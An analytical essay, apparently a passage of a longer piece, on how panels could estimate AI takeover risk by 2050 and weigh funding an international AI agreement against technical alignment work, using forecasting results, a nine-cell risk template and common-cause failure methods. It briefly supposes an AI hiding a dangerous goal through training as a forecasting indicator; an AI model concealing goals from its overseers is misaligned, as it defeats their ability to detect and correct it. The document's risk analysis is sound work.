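In 2025 FRI checked the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. One of the questions was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025.

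Forecasters who expected slower progress also expected more time for both alignment and diplomacy, so their estimates of the danger may well be too low. But a forecaster surprised by the speed of progress could also be surprised by how well safety methods keep up. FRI found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the scores don't show whether the optimists or the pessimists are better judges of the long-term danger.

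FRI then brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After about eight weeks of reading and discussion in 2023, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. When FRI asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at about 30% and 40%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous. That affects the comparison between alignment and coordination, since a person who expects the danger in 2150 will see more value in slow diplomacy than one who expects it in 2030.

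Since 2025, FRI has also regularly surveyed a panel of more than 300 experts on AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. In an early round, they gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether a new incident changes their views.

None of FRI's main results compares the risk with an agreement to the risk without one. The figures average over futures with and without an agreement, and in 2019 Ofer complained that published estimates did the same. Greenblatt and Lifland have made the conditional estimates, and Christiano's coin-flip estimate is also conditional, but each is one person's judgement, not a panel's.

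### Why nobody can score the main question

Forecasting bodies usually score a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a takeover by 2050 a 5% chance and another gives it 20%. If there is a takeover, probably nobody will be able to score the forecasts. If there isn't, they score 0.0025 and 0.04, and the first person wins. But if the true chance was 20%, the first person was wrong and still had a four-in-five chance of winning.

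Luck averages out over many similar questions, but slowly, and the world gets only one chance to avoid a takeover. If one forecaster says 20% for events that happen 10% of the time, and another correctly says 10%, the second scores better by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck moves the difference by about 0.06 on a typical question. It takes about 144 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice the size of the remaining noise.

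Questions about an agreement are harder still. A forecast of the risk given an agreement can be scored only if one is reached, so if the chance of that is 10%, the forecast has a 90% chance of being void. The benefit of an agreement is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Nobody can observe both, so any estimate of the benefit will still depend on judgement, even in 2100.

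One partial remedy is to score people on near-term indicators, which are events within a few years that should be more likely if their long-term view is right. For example, a concerned forecaster who puts the chance of AI takeover at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 1% could agree to watch whether tests catch an AI hiding a dangerous goal throughout its training.

| | Chance that tests catch one | Takeover risk if they do | Takeover risk if they don't |
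|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 33% | 30% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 4% | 0.7% |

If the tests detect such a system, the concerned forecaster scores better because they gave it a higher chance. Both forecasters would also raise their final estimates, which would widen the gap between them from 19 to 26 percentage points, although the higher estimate would be only seven or eight times the lower one instead of twenty. Indicators can therefore show who understands the next few years better without producing agreement on the final number. FRI's sceptics and concerned participants also looked for such indicators, and even the best ones they found would have closed only a small part of the gap.

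The other remedy, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another panel's answer. Neither panel can see the other's work. If each panel expects the other to try hard to find the truth, its best way to predict the other's answer is to do the same. In an experiment that Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2021, people rewarded this way were about as accurate on checkable questions as people rewarded for accuracy. Superforecasters then used the method to estimate how different pandemic policies would change the number of deaths. A treaty poses the same kind of problem, because people need an estimate for each policy but the world will follow only one.

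FRI also used the method in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Two panels that both answer 5% earn full marks even when the evidence supports 20%, so the two groups might well have rewarded each other for a shared mistake. When panels have opposite biases, a forecaster who knows the other panel is sceptical also gains by giving a sceptical answer. Dividing one mixed group into two at random avoids this second problem, but the panels can still share a mistake.

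### Five criteria for an estimator

A credible estimator needs to understand both AI alignment and international coordination, since negotiators and AI researchers each left out half of the problem. A record of scored forecasts is useful even if it covers only near-term questions, because it reveals who is confident and often wrong. Estimators should have nothing to gain from a particular answer. They all have to answer the same question, with the same outcome, date and kind of agreement. They should also publish their reasoning, so that critics can tell whether a low estimate reflects pessimism about politics or about technology.

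The last two criteria concern how an organiser runs the exercise. Anyone could meet them by agreeing to the wording and writing down their reasons, so only the other three distinguish the candidates.

| Candidate | Knowledge of both routes | Scored record | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Strong on alignment, weaker on diplomacy | Little for the company as a whole | High: revenue depends on continuing |
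| Campaign groups for a halt | Varies, with detailed work on treaties at MIRI | Little | High: their purpose depends on the answer |
| Government institutes | Good access to models and officials | Little in public | Moderate to high: they answer to governments |
| Forecasting bodies | Broad but often shallow | Best available, but poor on AI progress | Low to moderate, depending on funders |
| Mixed panel | Good if it includes all the specialists | Depends on its members | Mixed, with members on opposite sides |

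AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave. An estimate without their evidence would be worse, but they can supply that evidence without making the estimate themselves. Campaign groups can contribute in the same way. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, is detailed enough for a panel to use as its definition of an agreement, even if the panel disagrees with the odds MIRI gives.

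A government institute can see secret intelligence about a rival's AI programme, which matters a great deal for verification. But its government may be negotiating, or may have ruled negotiation out. The Associated Press reports that David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, has said the United States can neither trust China nor verify its commitments. An American institute that published a high estimate of the chance of successful verification would publicly contradict him.

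Forecasting bodies have less at stake in the answer, though their funders may have views. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that around 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work, urged him and his brother not to talk to the US government about AI risk. He recalled them arguing that officials would ignore the risk and race to build the technology. This is only his account, and the brothers soon ignored the advice. If it is accurate, a funder's political strategy can affect what experts say in public, so a panel should disclose its funders.

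A mixed panel has the best chance of meeting all five criteria. No member has to be neutral if people with opposite stakes answer the same questions and see each other's arguments. Choosing the members is difficult, though, because a single appointment can change the result substantially. Suppose five members put the takeover risk at 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%, giving a median of 5%. Replacing the member who says 0.5% with someone who says 30% would raise the median to 20%, even if the other four kept their estimates.

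Supporters of each route should therefore agree on the panel's members and on how to combine their answers before anyone gives a number. The panel should publish every individual answer beside the combined one. Serving officials could take part anonymously, because a negotiator's public pessimism about a treaty could make it more likely to fail.

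## A template for the estimate, worked with numbers

Members of a mixed panel can compare their answers only if they all fill in the same form. The form below has four parts: a definition of success, levels of success for each route, the chance and danger of every combination of levels, and the effect of extra effort. Figures without a source are invented.

### One outcome and one date

The organisers first choose an outcome that both routes could bring about. Two choices are defensible:

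1. No AI takeover by the end of 2050.
2. No AI takeover and no lasting concentration of power by the end of 2050.

The first is easier to state, and most published estimates come closer to it. The second also counts a dictatorship built on aligned AI as a failure, but it needs more careful wording. Organisers might specify that a small group controls most of the world's military and economic power, and that no election, court or rival could realistically remove it. Even in 2050, they would still have to forecast whether that control will last. Requiring it to have already lasted five years would be easier to check but would miss a seizure of power in 2048.

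A panel can use both definitions if its members apply the same forecasts to each. Neither definition covers the years after 2050, so members should also estimate the chance of a later takeover in worlds that reach 2050 without superintelligence.

### Three levels for each route

The "three pillars" model, loosely based on a conversation with MIRI's Nate Soares, describes partial success more fully than most models do. Its pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about when to deploy AI, and coordination between those able to deploy it. Strong success on one pillar largely removes the need for success on the others. Partial success on one is enough only when combined with partial success elsewhere, and if one pillar fails, another must succeed strongly.

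For example, alignment partly succeeds if researchers find a solution a few months or years after the first developer could deploy AGI, and can tell that it works. Coordination partly succeeds if nobody is under undue pressure to deploy an unsafe system, perhaps because companies cooperate or one has a strong lead.

In this model, victory can be thought of as 100 points, which could be split almost equally among the three pillars or 90–5–5. Progress on one pillar can make progress on another easier. For example, a reliable way to read an AI's mind might earn 60 points for alignment, and another 60 for deployment would then take little effort because leaders could see which systems were safe. The points are only an aid to intuition. A simple sum would count a 100–0–0 split as victory, but in the model each pillar generally needs some minimal progress.

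A forecasting panel has to change these definitions. If strong success means whatever makes the other pillars unnecessary, its low risk follows from the wording, as it did for Barnett and Scher's halt. The levels should describe things people could observe. A company's strong lead also doesn't belong to the coordination route, because it involves no agreement.

| Level | Alignment route | Coordination route |
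|---|---|---|
| Strong | By the time anyone can build superintelligence, outside experts broadly agree that affordable methods will align it | An agreement that includes the US and China limits the most capable AI for at least ten years, with working inspections |
| Partial | Methods work for AI that matches top human experts, but nobody knows whether they work beyond that | An agreement limits the most capable AI for one to ten years, or for longer with a major gap in membership or inspections |
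| Failure | Neither of the above | No binding limit, or one that lasts less than a year |

A three-year pause is therefore a partial success. If nobody can build superintelligence by 2050, the panel judges alignment as it stands on that date.

A third set of levels for deployment decisions would give 27 combinations. The form has only nine and includes deployment in the risk estimates. For instance, a member estimating the risk with strong alignment and no agreement has to allow for the chance that a developer won't use the available methods.

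### Filling in the nine cells

For each cell, we estimate how likely the world is to end up there and how likely it is to fail the success definition if it does. This gives a sum of nine terms, instead of the four in the sum at the start.

Members first give the chances of the three coordination levels. They then give the chances of the three alignment levels, assuming each coordination level in turn, so they don't have to guess a correlation. Each set of three adds up to 100%, so this takes two numbers for coordination and six for alignment. The nine risks bring the total to seventeen, and the second success definition requires another nine.

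One member's answers for the first definition might look like this. Each cell gives the chance of that alignment level given the row, followed by the risk of a takeover.

| Coordination | Strong alignment | Partial alignment | Alignment fails | Risk for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (10%) | 50%, risk 2% | 30%, risk 20% | 20%, risk 40% | 15% |
| Partial (15%) | 30%, risk 10% | 40%, risk 40% | 30%, risk 70% | 40% |
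| Failure (75%) | 15%, risk 20% | 35%, risk 60% | 50%, risk 80% | 64% |

```
Total risk = 0.10 × 15%  +  0.15 × 40%  +  0.75 × 64%  =  55.5%
```

The member can check these answers by using the table to calculate the chance of a strong agreement given strong alignment. Strong alignment occurs in 20.75% of all worlds, and both occur in 5%, so the chance is 5 / 20.75, or 24%. If that looks too high, some of the answers need to change.

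The table also shows how ignoring dependence distorts the estimate. Averaged over the rows, the chances of strong, partial and failed alignment are 20.75%, 35.25% and 44%. If the member used these averages in every row, the total risk would be 54.9%, almost the same as before. But the risk under a strong agreement would rise from 15% to 25%, and the difference in risk with and without one would shrink from 45 percentage points to 33. The member would underestimate the value of an agreement by about a quarter, and the error would be hard to notice from the total.

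### How engineers treat shared causes

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have worked for more than thirty years on a related problem, which is that a single cause can disable all of a plant's spare pumps, valves and generators at once. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items did. Two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because someone miscalibrated both, or because they share a connection that has clogged.

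In the beta-factor method, β is the share of an item's failures that come from a cause common to all the items. It is also the chance that a failure is shared, given that one item has failed. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at one tenth, so let β be 10%:

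```
If all failures were independent:   0.01 × 0.01        =  0.0001     (1 in 10,000)

Shared failures:                    0.10 × 0.01        =  0.001
Separate failures of both pumps:    (0.90 × 0.01)²     =  0.000081
Both pumps fail:                                       ≈  0.00108    (about 1 in 925)
```

Because a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, a double failure is almost eleven times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently. With a third identical pump, the probability that all of them fail would fall only to about 0.001, because spares don't reduce the risk from the shared cause. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, keeping the units apart, and avoiding shared power or controls.

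That advice also applies to AI. Another alignment team with the same methods and deadline adds little protection against whatever would defeat the existing teams. An agreement is a more diverse backup, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons.

The number β doesn't apply here because the method assumes similar items and a shared cause that makes all of them fail, whereas a treaty and a research programme have little in common. The method also can't represent failures that make other failures less likely. Rausand gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other, so when one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions. Similarly, an alignment failure could make a coordination failure less likely by frightening governments into an agreement.

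Values of β also depend on experience with the equipment. One international standard derives them from a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, which gives between 1% and 10% for sensors. Nuclear risk analysts now mostly use more detailed methods, including one based on how often one, two or more components have failed at once. Even they have fewer new events to count. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that common-cause events in the US regulator's database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor method for software in control systems. No record exists of repeated attempts at alignment and treaties from which to count joint failures, so the form relies on conditional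 questions.

Engineers also model known shared causes as separate events, and a panel can do the same. Members list the main reasons each route might fail and mark those that appear on both lists. For the most important shared reason, probably very fast AI progress, they fill in the form twice, once assuming it happens and once assuming progress is slow. How often failures spread can vary widely by cause. In one set of starting estimates that Ma and colleagues describe, the share of failures that spread to other components was about two to three times higher for environmental causes, such as heat or debris, than for failures in general.

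Rausand also warns that when engineers protect a pump against a shared cause of failure, they lower β, but the standard method holds the pump's total failure rate constant, so its separate failures appear to become more common. A panel could easily repeat this mistake. A member who thinks better security would stop the theft of AI models should lower each route's own chance of failure, as well as the chance that both fail together.

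### What one more point is worth

A funder can't decide where the next million dollars should go from the total risk of 55.5% alone. It helps to reduce the table to two kinds of world, those with a strong agreement (a "deal") and all the others. The risk with a deal is 15%, the same as Kokotajlo's figure for catastrophe under AI 2040's plan, and the average risk in the other two rows is 60%.

```
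Now:                              0.10 × 15%  +  0.90 × 60%  =  55.5%
A deal is one point likelier:     0.11 × 15%  +  0.89 × 60%  =  55.05%   (0.45 points less)
No-deal risk is one point lower:  0.10 × 15%  +  0.90 × 59%  =  54.6%    (0.9 points less)
```

Cutting the risk without a deal by one point lowers the overall risk twice as much as raising the chance of a deal by one point. Effort on a deal therefore does better only if it raises the chance of a deal by more than two points for each point that the same effort on technical work would cut from the no-deal risk. If p is the chance of a deal, a the risk with one and b the risk without one, this break-even rate is (1 − p) / (b − a).

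Suppose a budget could either raise the chance of a deal by 2.5 percentage points or lower the risk without a deal by one point. With the original figures, spending it on the deal lowers the overall risk by 1.125 points, compared with 0.9 for the other option. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total risk | Break-even rate | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 2.0 | Deal |
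| Chance of a deal is 3% | 58.7% | 2.2 | Deal |
| Chance of a deal is 40% | 42.0% | 1.3 | Deal |
| Risk with a deal is 7% | 54.7% | 1.7 | Deal |
| Risk with a deal is 28% | 56.8% | 2.8 | Technical work |
| Risk without a deal is 40% | 37.5% | 3.6 | Technical work |
| Risk without a deal is 80% | 73.5% | 1.4 | Deal |
| Technical work also lowers the risk with a deal by one point | 55.5% | 2.2 | Deal |
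| Half of the extra deals collapse and leave the risk at 60% | 55.5% | 4.0 | Technical work |
| Success also requires no lasting concentration of power | 62.0% | 3.0 | Technical work |

The 7% takeover risk under a strong international deal is Greenblatt's estimate, and the 28% is Lifland's. Switching between them changes the total risk by only about two points but reverses the ranking. Raising the chance of a deal from 3% to 40% lowers the total by almost 17 points but doesn't change the ranking.

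The overall odds and the value of extra effort can diverge like this because the odds depend on how likely each kind of world is, while the value of making a deal likelier depends on how much safer the world would be with one. A 3% chance of a deal is therefore not enough reason to dismiss campaigning for one. A low chance counts strongly against campaigning only if it also means that each extra percentage point would take a lot of effort to gain, which may be true but needs a separate estimate.

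In the last part of the form, members estimate how far $100 million over five years would raise the chances of a strong and a partial agreement, and how far the same money would lower the risk in each cell if it went to technical work. They should consider the agreements the extra money would produce, since these may be weaker than those governments would have reached anyway. The row with collapsing deals shows how much this can matter. They should also count partial agreements, since moving one percentage point of probability from a failed agreement to a partial one lowers the total risk in the nine-cell table by 0.24 points.

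The last row assumes that lasting concentrations of power add 20 points to the risk with a deal and 5 without one. If they added 5 points with a deal and 15 without, the break-even rate would fall to 1.6 and the deal would be the better route. Under the second definition of success, the ranking therefore depends on whether a deal would spread power or concentrate it.

These rankings apply to the next small sum of money. If technical work eventually cut the risk without a deal from 60% to 40%, an extra point of deal probability would be worth 0.25 points instead of 0.45. Research that helps only when there is plenty of time would make a deal more valuable. If it cut the risk with a deal from 15% to 5%, the extra point would be worth 0.55 points.

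### The objection of false precision

This arithmetic may give guesses an authority they don't deserve. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is past experience, as when an insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

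They think a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because errors about very rare events barely change a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce those estimates.

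Parts of this argument apply less to the form than to estimates of extinction risk. The thought experiment concerns chances below 1%, while the figures that decide the ranking here are mostly between 7% and 80%. Past arms control agreements are also a rough guide to the chance of a deal, though not to the risk that remains under one. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers as grounds for public policy, where governments have to justify the burdens they impose on people, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation choosing between two grants is closer to those private decision-makers than to a government restricting what developers may release.

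Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to their essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that stated probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. The first argument applies mainly to near-term questions.

Another criticism accepts that estimates need numbers but objects to using only one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides they haven't seen. Going by the visible sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the unseen sides could hold anywhere from zero to three stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance.

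He suggests that experts divide their judgement into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could mean 25% certainty that it will, 75% certainty that it won't, and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker would probably want to respond differently to the two.

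Panel members can add this to the form. Suppose one member divides the no-deal risk into 30% certainty of a takeover, 20% certainty of none and 50% ignorance. Leaving out the ignorance gives 30 / (30 + 20), or the 60% used above. Belief is 30%, and Plausibility, which includes the ignorance, is 80%. If the member treats these as the ends of a range, the total risk runs from 28.5% to 73.5%, and the break-even rate from 6.0 down to 1.4. Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined estimates from experts who contradict each other, so the panel should work out a separate range for each member.

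The exercise is still useful with such wide ranges, because the choice may depend only on how much a deal would lower the risk. With a 10% chance of a deal and the budget described above, pursuing the deal is the better use of money if it would lower the risk by more than 36 points. Suppose one member puts the risk at 15% with a deal and 60% without, and another puts it at 30% and 80%. They disagree about the total risk, but both would spend the money on a deal, since they think it would lower the risk by 45 and 50 points. A third member who gives 5% and 35% would spend it elsewhere, because the difference is only 30 points. The panel's time is best spent on estimating this difference, since settling the first two members' dispute about the total wouldn't change the decision.

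A similar test shows when inflated estimates change the ranking. If every risk estimate is twice the true figure, the true risks are 7.5% with a deal and 30% without one, and an extra percentage point of deal probability removes half as much risk. Technical work then comes out ahead if it still removes a full percentage point of risk. If it removes a fixed share of the risk, its benefit also halves and the ranking stays the same.

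Averages can hide a disagreement that a range would show. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Smaller differences can have the same effect. Suppose a panel is evenly split between a no-deal risk of 30% and one of 90%. The average is 60%, so if the panel has to choose today, it should put the budget into the deal, for an expected gain of 1.125 points. But the deal would gain only 0.375 points if the lower figure is right, compared with 0.9 for technical work, and 1.875 if the higher figure is right. Finding out which is right before spending the money would raise the expected gain to about 1.39 points, so research on that question would have some value.

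The least certain input is probably how much deal probability or technical risk reduction a given budget buys. In the table, the break-even rate runs from 1.3 to 4.0 points of deal probability per point of technical risk reduction. Someone confident that the actual rate is at least five would choose the deal in every row, and someone confident that it is only one would always choose technical work. If the panel can only place the rate between one and ten, more careful estimates of takeover risk won't settle the choice. Evidence of what past campaigns and research grants have achieved for their money would help more.
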